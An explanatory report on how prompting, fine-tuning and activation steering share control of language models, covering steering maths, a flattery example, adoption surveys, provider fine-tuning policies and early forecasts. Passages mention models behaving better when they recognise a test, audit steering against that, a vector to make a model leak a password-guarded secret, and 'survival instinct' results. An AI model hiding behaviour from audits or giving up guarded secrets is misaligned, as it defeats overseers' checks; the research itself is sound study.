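# How prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering may share control of large language models

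## What are prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Three methods can change how the model behaves. *Prompting* changes the input text. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, which changes the numbers stored inside it. *Activation steering* changes the model's intermediate calculations while it runs, without changing the input text or the stored numbers. Researchers also call it activation engineering or representation steering.

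Activation steering is the newest of the three methods. It grew out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, where researchers altered internal calculations to test their theories about them. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering should now be considered a way of adapting a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. In their analogy, fine-tuning reshapes a landscape, prompting picks a different starting point on it, and steering deflects the path across it.

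### From text to the next word

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that supplies a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a small early model, $d$ is 1,600; in GPT-3 it is 12,288. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running total as a *residual stream*. At one token's position it grows like this:

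$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, $h_\ell$ is the token's list of $d$ numbers after that layer, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer's two parts contribute. The attention part computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted average of the numbers at those positions. This is the only step that moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

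The entries of all these matrices are the model's *weights*. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user. The $h$ values are *activations*, which the model computes again for each text.

After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN (layer normalisation) rescales the list to a standard size. $W_U$, the *unembedding matrix*, converts the rescaled list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all the results, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

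Suppose a broadband customer writes that they held the router's reset button for ten seconds, and asks whether that was right. Suppose also that the reply can start with only three words: "What" (as in "What a brilliant question!"), "Yes" and "Ten". Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the score for "What" to 0 changes the probabilities to about 21%, 58% and 21%, so the customer will probably get a plain answer. Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all change these scores, but they intervene at different points.

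The scores form gradually across the layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained small decoders to identify the likely next token at every layer of eight models. The token that the model finally ranked first was in first place at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at 35% by the end of a first phase lasting roughly a fifth of the model's depth. A middle phase, about 59% of the depth, narrowed down the candidates, and the final layers put the top token into a form that $W_U$ can decode. An intervention partway through the layers therefore takes effect while several continuations are still possible.

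### Prompting: changing the input

The broadband company's problem with flattery is common. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) count praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the user's contribution warrants, given how well that user would be expected to do. For example, warm congratulations on a correct sum would be appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, though newer models have since overtaken both. The company's goal is therefore to remove unearned praise while keeping replies courteous.

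The easiest thing to try is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's messages. The company's developer adds a line: "Answer the question directly. Do not compliment the customer or the question." The developer might also paste in a few sample exchanges with plain replies, since a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Documents that a search tool fetches and inserts also count as prompting.

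When a customer writes in, the model receives a single sequence of tokens with the new line near the front. At each layer, attention blends activations from the line's positions into later ones, which changes the activations at the final position. This lowers the score for "What" without changing the weights. The developer tries the prompt on a batch of old messages, reads the replies and rewords the line. Deleting the line undoes the change completely.

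Customers also write part of the prompt, and their wording affects how the model behaves. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared replies to a bare message with replies to the same message followed by "What do you think?" Neither version asked for flattery, but with the added question, excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% of replies in GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Fine-tuning: changing the weights

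For fine-tuning, the developer collects perhaps a thousand customer messages and pairs each with a reply free of flattery. Call a message $x$, the reply the company wants $y$, and the full set of weights $\Phi$. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the reply's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In words: go through the good replies token by token, check how probable the current model makes each one, and adjust the weights a little in whatever direction raises those probabilities. After enough rounds, "Yes" outscores "What" even when the system prompt doesn't mention compliments.

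Adjusting every weight in a big model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the standard shortcut, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The *rank* $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, but with $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold only 98,304. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. In practice, a fixed constant also multiplies $BA$. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, or store it separately and add it only when the model is serving the company's customers.

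*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example replies but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of $B$ and $A$. A thousand plain replies about routers should fit well within that capacity.

Fine-tuning can use *reinforcement learning* as well as example replies. The model generates its own replies, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This counts as fine-tuning because it changes the weights. *Developer training* is fine-tuning by the model's maker, and *customer fine-tuning* is fine-tuning by a business or anyone else who uses the model. Developer training may cause models to flatter users. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that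 preference models, which grade replies by predicting what people will like, reward sycophantic replies, which flatter users or defer to them.

### Steering: changing the activations

Steering keeps the company's prompt and the model's weights as they were. At a chosen layer, while the model is composing its reply, the software running it adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

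The list $v$ is the *steering vector*. It has $d$ entries, like $h_\ell$, and points in a direction associated with some behaviour. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. If $v$ points towards flattery, a positive $\alpha$ makes the model flatter more and a negative $\alpha$ makes it flatter less. The later layers then process $h'_\ell$ in the same way they would have processed $h_\ell$.

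Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, got usable vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued another text. The model then continued an opening about hating someone with a declaration of love. A vector from one pair is noisy, though, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences between hundreds of pairs so that the irrelevant ones would cancel.

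The general recipe is *difference-in-means*. Take a set $D^+$ of texts that show the behaviour and a set $D^-$ of texts that don't, record the activations $h(x)$ for each text $x$ at one layer, average each set and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The bars mean "the number of texts in". For the broadband company, the developer takes some customer messages and writes two replies to each, one flattering and one plain, with the same facts in both. Imagine a model with only two activations per token, and three messages:

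| Customer message | $h$ for flattering reply | $h$ for plain reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router reset | (5, 6) | (2, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Late bill | (4, 7) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Slow connection | (6, 5) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
| **Mean** | **(5, 6)** | **(2, 2)** | **(3, 4)** |

The difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length 1, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

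We can measure how far an activation leans towards flattery by multiplying it by $v$ entry by entry and adding the results. The flattering mean scores $5 \times 0.6 + 6 \times 0.8 = 7.8$ and the plain mean scores 2.8. Suppose that partway through a reply to a new customer, the activation is $(4, 5)$, which scores 6.4. If the developer has set $\alpha = -3$, the steered activation is $(4, 5) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.6)$, which scores 3.4, close to the plain replies. At $\alpha = -15$ it would be $(-5, -7)$, far from any activation the model produced for either kind of reply. In real models, Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the writing, and they kept to a modest range.

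Applying the formula requires choosing where to read the activations, where to add the vector and how strongly to add it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) builds a vector that makes a model endorse users' mistaken beliefs. It uses 100 pairs of answers and averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer at layer 20. It then adds the scaled vector at layers 19, 20 and 21, on the last token of the prompt and on every token the model generates. Other researchers read the activations at a single token, or add the vector at one layer. Researchers find the best layer by trial and error, and Panickssery and colleagues tried them all. The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the lengths of $v$ and $h$, so strengths don't carry over between papers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors of length 1 and needs coefficients of −2,000 on a Gemma model and −200 on a Qwen model.

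In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed a praise vector this way and tested whether steering with it also changed how often the model agreed with users. In Qwen3-30B, steering changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the two effects on agreement averaged 0.4 points. In the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points. These results are good evidence that praise has its own direction, but weaker evidence that steering would work for the broadband company. The main tests increased praise, on simple sums and facts, using vectors from replies into which the researchers had inserted compliments. They did not test whether steering can reduce flattery that a model produces unprompted in real service chats.

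The arithmetic also returns a vector for any two sets of text, whether or not the vector is useful. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports finding no working direction for giving in when a user pushes back. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a vector that reduced agreement with users' opinions but also reduced agreement with correct statements. If every flattering example in the company's set were also the friendlier one, its vector would probably remove friendliness along with the praise.

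Difference-in-means is the simplest of three main families of steering, which Ostermann and colleagues distinguish by where the intervention comes from:

- *Difference-based* steering subtracts the activations for one set of texts from those for another, as above.
- *Trained* steering uses optimisation, much as fine-tuning does, to search for the change to the activations that best produces the desired outputs, while the weights stay frozen.
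- *Sparse-autoencoder* steering first trains a separate tool, the sparse autoencoder, to break activations into many parts that people can often interpret, and then turns one of those parts up or down.

All three methods affect the output by changing the model's activations, so it is unclear how separate they are. In practice, they are easy to tell apart. The broadband company would edit a text file for prompting, train and store new weights for fine-tuning, or modify the software that runs the model for activation steering.

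### Three senses of "share of control"

Most real systems combine the methods. The developer has already trained the company's chatbot, which runs under a system prompt and might get a steering vector next year. There are at least three answers to what share of control steering would then have.

*Deployment share* is the fraction of deployed systems that use a method. Measuring it requires a survey, and the shares can add up to far more than 100% because one chatbot can use all three methods. The result also depends on what counts as fine-tuning. Practically every commercial chatbot uses it if developer training counts, but many don't if only customer fine-tuning counts. Research attention is a poor substitute for deployment share. Ostermann and colleagues counted methods in conference abstracts from 2020 to 2025 and found that steering's proportion grew while fine-tuning's fell, but these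 counts don't show how many deployed systems use each method.

*Causal share* is how much of a change in behaviour a method causes. Measuring it requires an experiment that switches methods on and off separately. *Precedence* is which method prevails when two of them conflict, such as when the system prompt forbids compliments and a steering vector promotes them.

An experiment by Panickssery and colleagues helps to show how the last two come apart. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, system prompts for or against a behaviour, combined these with steering for or against it (multipliers of 1 and −1), and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the matching answer on 50 multiple-choice questions. Four of their seven behaviours:

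| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt for | Steering for | Both for | Prompt for, steering against | Prompt against, steering for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

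For corrigibility, the prompt alone adds 0.22 and steering alone adds 0.26, but together they add 0.36, so their effects overlap. If we credit the prompt first, steering gets the remaining 0.14, and if we credit steering first, the prompt gets 0.10. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the two orders and gives the prompt 0.16 and steering 0.20, or causal shares of 44% and 56%. Using only one order would give steering a share of either 39% or 72%.

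Causal share also depends on the starting point. These figures start from a chat model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. If they started from the raw text predictor that existed before the developer's training, that training would surely have a large causal share.

The two right-hand columns show which method prevails when the two conflict. On survival instinct, steering prevails in both directions, moving the score from the untouched model's 0.35 down to 0.29 or up to 0.54. On corrigibility, the two methods nearly cancel out. On refusal, whichever method pushes towards refusing prevails slightly. Steering towards sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score, so the last column doesn't show which method prevails for that behaviour. All these results depend on the chosen steering strength. A larger multiplier might have made steering prevail more often, but with somewhat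 worse writing.

A forecast that steering will hold "a tenth of control" by 2030 is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that one chatbot in ten uses a steering vector, that steering accounts for a tenth of the difference between a model's behaviour with and without any intervention, or that steering prevails in a tenth of its conflicts with prompts and training. These shares can differ in the same year. If a handful of AI companies used steering only as a safety override, its deployment share could be tiny and its causal share on an ordinary day close to zero, even if it overrode the system prompt every time the two conflicted.

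## How is control divided among the three methods today?

In late 2026, developer training and prompting provide nearly all the control over commercial chatbots. A minority of businesses also fine-tune the models they use, but OpenAI is withdrawing that option. Steering has been used in a public demonstration, at least one commercial product and safety testing, but the leading AI companies don't offer it to their customers.

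### How training gives prompts their authority

A raw text predictor has no particular tendency to obey a system prompt. Given the broadband company's line "Do not compliment the customer or the question", it might well continue with more lines of a style guide, because documents with such lines often do. Developer training turns the predictor into a model that treats the line as an instruction, and teaches it whose instructions to follow when two conflict. Developers can do this with examples in which messages from different sources conflict, rewarding replies that follow the source with more authority.

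OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

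Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority, and OpenAI calls the ordering of these levels the *chain of command*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found the ordering fundamentally unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and neither businesses nor users can override them. User-level principles hold unless the user explicitly overrides them. Guidelines are weak defaults, which the model may drop when the context merely implies that someone would want it to.

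If the broadband company's system prompt told the chatbot to give out other customers' home addresses, a model that followed the Spec would refuse, because the root level is meant to prevent the exposure of private information. The line about compliments breaks no root-level rule, so the model should obey it. If a customer asks for shorter answers, the model should give them unless the system prompt rules this out. Where nobody has given an instruction, the Spec's defaults apply. One default that bears on flattery is that the model shouldn't adopt a perspective just because it thinks the business or user would like to hear it, though either can explicitly ask it to argue from a particular one.

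Developer training therefore sets limits that no prompt should be able to override, along with defaults that almost any prompt can change. System prompts and users' messages control everything in between, and OpenAI decides how much that is. Its October revision moved the rule about controlling an action's side effects from root level to user level and retired most of the detailed style guidance, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer. On paper, both changes shift some control from training to prompting. The first may matter little in practice. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it has no functional effect given what users could already do.

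Training also makes the model treat some parts of the prompt differently from others. In the Spec's 2025 editions, documents fetched by a search tool had no authority by default, so a model should treat an instruction hidden in a web page as information about the page and carry on with its task. The web page and the system prompt reach the model as tokens in one sequence, separated by markers, and the model gives them different weight because its developer trained it to.

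All of this describes the intended order of precedence. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. For example, the Spec had a rule against sycophancy well before the October revision, but GPT-5.4 still praised users excessively in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic also trains its Claude models to follow a published document, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Both companies write down the intended behaviour in ordinary language and then instil it by fine-tuning.

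Customer fine-tuning has no level of its own in the chain of command. A model follows a system prompt because it was trained to, and customer fine-tuning changes the weights that this training produced. A business could fine-tune a model to reply plainly by default, but might also accidentally weaken some of the developer's limits.

### What businesses add

The best adoption figures cover *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools such as search. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues gathered these figures between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They interviewed 20 teams whose agents were serving real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on the 86 whose systems had reached production or a pilot.

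Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models as supplied, without fine-tuning them. Five fine-tuned models on example replies. Two of these did so consistently, and the other three did so only for business clients, when training data existed and the benefit justified the cost. Four of the five also ran untuned models alongside their fine-tuned ones. The remaining team, which worked on scientific discovery, used models trained with reinforcement learning.

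The paper's figure that 70% of production agents rely on prompting supplied models comes from these 20 interviews, not from the larger survey. Even a random sample of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers started with teams in their own professional network and worked outwards, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study is much stronger evidence that most teams don't fine-tune than that the share is 70%.

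Teams avoided fine-tuning because it took a lot of work and had to be repeated for each new version of the underlying model. Two teams said that the supplied models already met their needs. Tight limits on response time may lead teams to fine-tune, since three of the four teams with such limits did, but four teams are too few to establish a pattern.

Most teams put their effort into prompts, which are still mostly written by people. Survey respondents described how they built the system prompts for 53 deployed agents. People wrote 34% of these prompts entirely by hand and drafted another 45% with help from a language model. Only 9% involved software that searches for better wording. Just over half of the agents had prompts shorter than 500 tokens, which is less than a page, while a few had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. In the interviews, very long prompts usually belonged to agents that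 dealt with outside clients and needed many safeguards.

Prompts can depend on a particular model too. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its existing setup. But a developer can reword a prompt in an afternoon without collecting new training data.

Developer training and prompting each had a deployment share of essentially 100% among these 20 teams, and customer fine-tuning had 30%. There is no figure for steering because it fits none of the categories the researchers analysed: choice of model, weight tuning, prompts, system architecture and software frameworks. Most of the teams would have struggled to use steering anyway, because 17 of the 20 used closed models.

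### What providers allow

The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so they can always prompt the model. They can fine-tune it only if the developer offers to train and host a customised version, and they can steer it only if the developer lets them alter activations on its servers. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and use all three methods.

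| Model | Prompting | Customer fine-tuning | Steering by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Yes | Active existing customers only; no new training from 6 January 2027 | No |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Through Amazon's Bedrock service (as of May 2026) | No |
| Google's Gemini | Yes | Through Google's Vertex AI service (as of May 2026) | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

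OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to the schedule in its developer documentation. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

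Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they were built on, which for many customers will be soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could use the result for about a week. OpenAI suggests replacing all these models with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. Some customers may be able to keep an old model running longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

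OpenAI still recommended fine-tuning to businesses in 2025, when it compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email explaining its change of mind. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI has an interest in calling a service unnecessary when it is closing it, but its explanation agrees with what Pan and colleagues had heard from development teams the year before.

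Other providers have kept fine-tuning open, mostly through business channels. Anthropic never offered a self-serve version, according to Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*, and Google offers tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI developers. Sawers reported in May that businesses could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud and Gemini through Google's. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers in February 2026. Hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). That is substantial use, but we can't calculate a deployment share without knowing how many customers use the untuned versions.

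A business that fine-tunes a closed model depends on the provider's timetable for retiring models. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who runs a commercial service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asks whether it will stop working when Google retires that model, and whether any Gemini 3 model will accept tuning. A business that relies only on a system prompt could start using the new model immediately, though it would have to test the prompt and perhaps reword it.

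A business that uses an open-weight model can keep it for as long as it likes, train LoRA additions for it and write its own steering code. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, has accepted steering vectors since 2024. Only 3 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had chosen open models. These teams generally did so because they had a very large volume of work or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data.

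OpenAI's withdrawal will probably reduce the number of businesses that fine-tune, but the total amount of customer fine-tuning could still grow. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications. Voss argues that a few companies with specialist staff, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever. They run reinforcement learning continuously on data from their own products. Voss says everyone else now leaves the model unchanged and improves the prompts, tools and tests around it. If Voss is right, a survey that counts businesses will show customer fine-tuning in decline even though much of the most heavily used coding software depends on it.

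### Where steering is in use

The best-known steered model is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic made available to the public for about a day in May 2024. Researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a part of the model's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held that part at a high value. The model then brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects, and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. The demonstration showed that steering could override the ordinary behaviour of a large commercial model, but not that it could make such a model more useful.

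Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a product that let developers turn individual parts of a sparse autoencoder, called *features*, up and down. Its sales argument, set out in November 2024 in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, was that steering should add to prompting and often make fine-tuning unnecessary. A developer would still write a careful system prompt, then adjust features where the prompt fell short. In one of Goodfire's examples, a business has ten groups of customers who want different amounts of brevity and technical detail, and it adjusts a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. In another, a customer-service agent offers bigger discounts when the model's activations indicate an angry customer. Goodfire recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge, which steering can't supply.

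By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API through which customers' software used the product. It gave no reason in its notice and has continued its interpretability research, so the closure is only weak evidence that customers didn't want steering. The original sales argument suggests a possible reason, however. Goodfire had noticed that its customers preferred to improve prompts and move to new models quickly, and presented steering as another way to do that. But a sparse autoencoder works for the model it was trained on, so moving to a new model means obtaining a new autoencoder and choosing features again, which is much harder than carrying over prompts.

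AI companies also use steering in the audits they carry out before releasing a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Auditors can look for a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests, steer against it and check whether the model misbehaves more. Customers normally receive the model without the steering, but the results can affect how the developer trains the model further or whether it releases the model. Steering's deployment share in such a case is zero, although it has had some influence on the released model's behaviour. Google DeepMind has also tested steering vectors on Gemini as a research project.

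*Activation monitoring* looks similar to steering but should not count towards its share, because a monitor only reads activations, whereas steering changes them. In the broadband example, a monitor would compute the reply's flattery score and perhaps block the reply or alert a member of staff. A company could monitor every conversation without steering any of them. The two can also work together, as in Goodfire's discount example, where a reading of the customer's anger triggers a change to the activations.

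### Why research share is not use share

Steering has a much larger presence in research than in products. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and from the main conferences on language processing. They counted a paper under steering if its abstract contained "steer", under prompting if it contained "prompt", and so on. Adding their two sets of conferences together gives these totals:

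| Year | Fine-tuning | LoRA and similar | Prompting | Steering | Steering as a share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 91 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 2021 | 150 | 28 | 37 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 216 | 60 | 266 | 17 | 3.0% |
| 2023 | 345 | 111 | 764 | 28 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 555 | 187 | 1,313 | 71 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 659 | 246 | 1,795 | 188 | 6.5% |

A paper that matches two categories counts in both. In their chart, Ostermann and colleagues instead divide by the number of distinct papers, which makes every method's share somewhat higher. By either measure, prompting overtook fine-tuning in 2022 and now dominates. Steering's share of matches stayed between about 2% and 3% until 2024, then doubled in a year.

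The keywords are crude. "Steer" also matches papers about steering a model with prompts, and the three matches from 2020 appeared well before Turner and colleagues introduced their method. "Prompt" is also a verb. Even with better keywords, the counts would reflect what interests researchers, which is often whatever is new or doesn't yet work well. A company can rewrite its system prompt every week without publishing anything about it. Academics also have easy access to the activations of open-weight models, while most of the businesses that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such access to the models they used.

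A method's share of research can differ greatly from its share of practical use. Fine-tuning's share of keyword matches in papers fell from 83% in 2020 to 23% in 2025, or from 89% to 31% with LoRA and similar methods included, yet practically every commercial chatbot still depends on developer training. For steering, research and use moved in opposite directions. The number of papers jumped in 2025, but by February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its steering API.

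## What has been forecast about the future mix?

No published forecast appears to give prompting, fine-tuning and steering a numerical share each. Most forecasts cover only one method, and few have a deadline. The most detailed come from the researchers who developed steering in 2023 and from critics who expected ordinary training to make it unnecessary. Steering has since worked on small models about as well as its developers hoped, but AI companies have adopted it much less.

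### The first bets on steering

In early 2023, AI safety researcher Alex Turner and colleagues studied a small neural network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes towards cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" during later runs, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Turner then made a second vector by comparing mazes with and without a path to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards that corner. The two vectors also worked when used together.

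Turner conjectured that the same arithmetic could change important properties of language models, such as how nice or deceptive they are, without retraining. Turner first estimated a 60% chance that steering could quickly change a language model's tendency to be nice. Turner lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after several other vectors had failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% five days later because of new results and related work by others.

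Before publishing any results on language models, Turner asked readers to predict them. Martin Randall, a reader, turned the questions into markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Three readers also posted their own probabilities under Turner's article. The last column below compares these with what the team reported in May 2023, mainly for GPT-2-XL:

| Question | Three readers' forecasts | What the team reported |
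|---|---|---|
| Does steering work for at least one vector? | 85%, 90%, 95% | Yes |
| Does it work better on larger models? | 55%, 75%, 55% | Unsettled, since nearly all the results came from one model |
| If it works well, can vectors be combined? | 70%, 80%, 60% | Apparently, in brief tests |
| Is it hard to do without badly degrading the model? | 50%, 25%, 25% | No, at moderate strengths |
| Is there a vector for truth-telling? | 50%, 10%, 25% | Not among the ten working examples |
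| For love? | 80%, 70%, 70% | Yes |
| For accepting death? | 80%, 20%, 70% | Yes |
| For speaking French? | 85%, 80%, 95% | Not after an hour's search |

The readers were right that steering would work, but wrong about the French vector, the one they were most confident about. The questions were also poor tests of steering's future share. Turner's team was to settle them by its own judgement, and all of them were about what steering could do, rather than whether a developer with a working vector would choose it over a prompt.

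### What Turner and colleagues expected steering to add

When Turner and colleagues published their results in May 2023, they argued that steering would complement prompting and fine-tuning. They said that a steering vector, unlike a prompt, takes up no space in the model's input, and its strength can vary continuously. A developer who wants slightly less flattery can turn down a multiplier, which is simpler than finding a slightly firmer sentence. Steering is also quicker to try than fine-tuning and takes less compute. Because it doesn't change the weights, whatever researchers have learned about them should still apply.

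Their boldest claim was that steering might reach properties the other methods can't. Training a model to produce nice-sounding words might only teach it to memorise those words in the training situations. A steering vector might instead strengthen whatever already makes the model behave nicely, and so affect its behaviour more widely. The team's paper *Activation Addition* (2023) makes the related claim that prompting and fine-tuning leave some of a model's capabilities unused.

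The evidence for all this was modest. In one experiment, the team added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict. At suitable layers, the vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings without raising it on sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence also lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences but raised it on the shipping ones, so the vector did something different from adding a word to the prompt. This is little evidence on whether steering beats good prompting. A skilled prompt writer would ask the model to talk about weddings a lot, and the researchers acknowledged that such a person wouldn't use one stray word.

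Turner and colleagues conceded that steering could not fully replace training such as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies people judge to be better. They reasoned that a vector for helpfulness can work only if the weights already contain some machinery for being helpful, some direction in the activations engages that machinery without disrupting much else, and researchers can find two inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. However good steering becomes, training has to supply the machinery. The team also allowed that steering might be useful only for minor changes of style.

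The concession has held up well, since every major chatbot depends on developer training. The team also hoped that steering would improve prompt engineering. That has not happened, at least at the businesses that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025, where developers mostly improved prompts by rewriting them.

Turner also gave a 65% chance that, within eight months of research, a competent team could succeed at a test Tristan Hume had suggested. The team would tell a capable model to keep a secret, such as "I hate dogs", unless the user gave a password, and check that it did. The team would then have to find a vector for being unable to keep secrets that, when added, made the model reveal the secret in a range of situations.

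This forecast is hard to score because it doesn't say how many situations would count as a range, and because its eight months refer to an amount of work rather than a deadline. It did not fail just because eight months passed. Work on refusal gives it some indirect support. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Keeping a secret partly means refusing to tell it, but a model that stops refusing harmful requests may still follow an instruction about a password.

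### Would steering become best practice?

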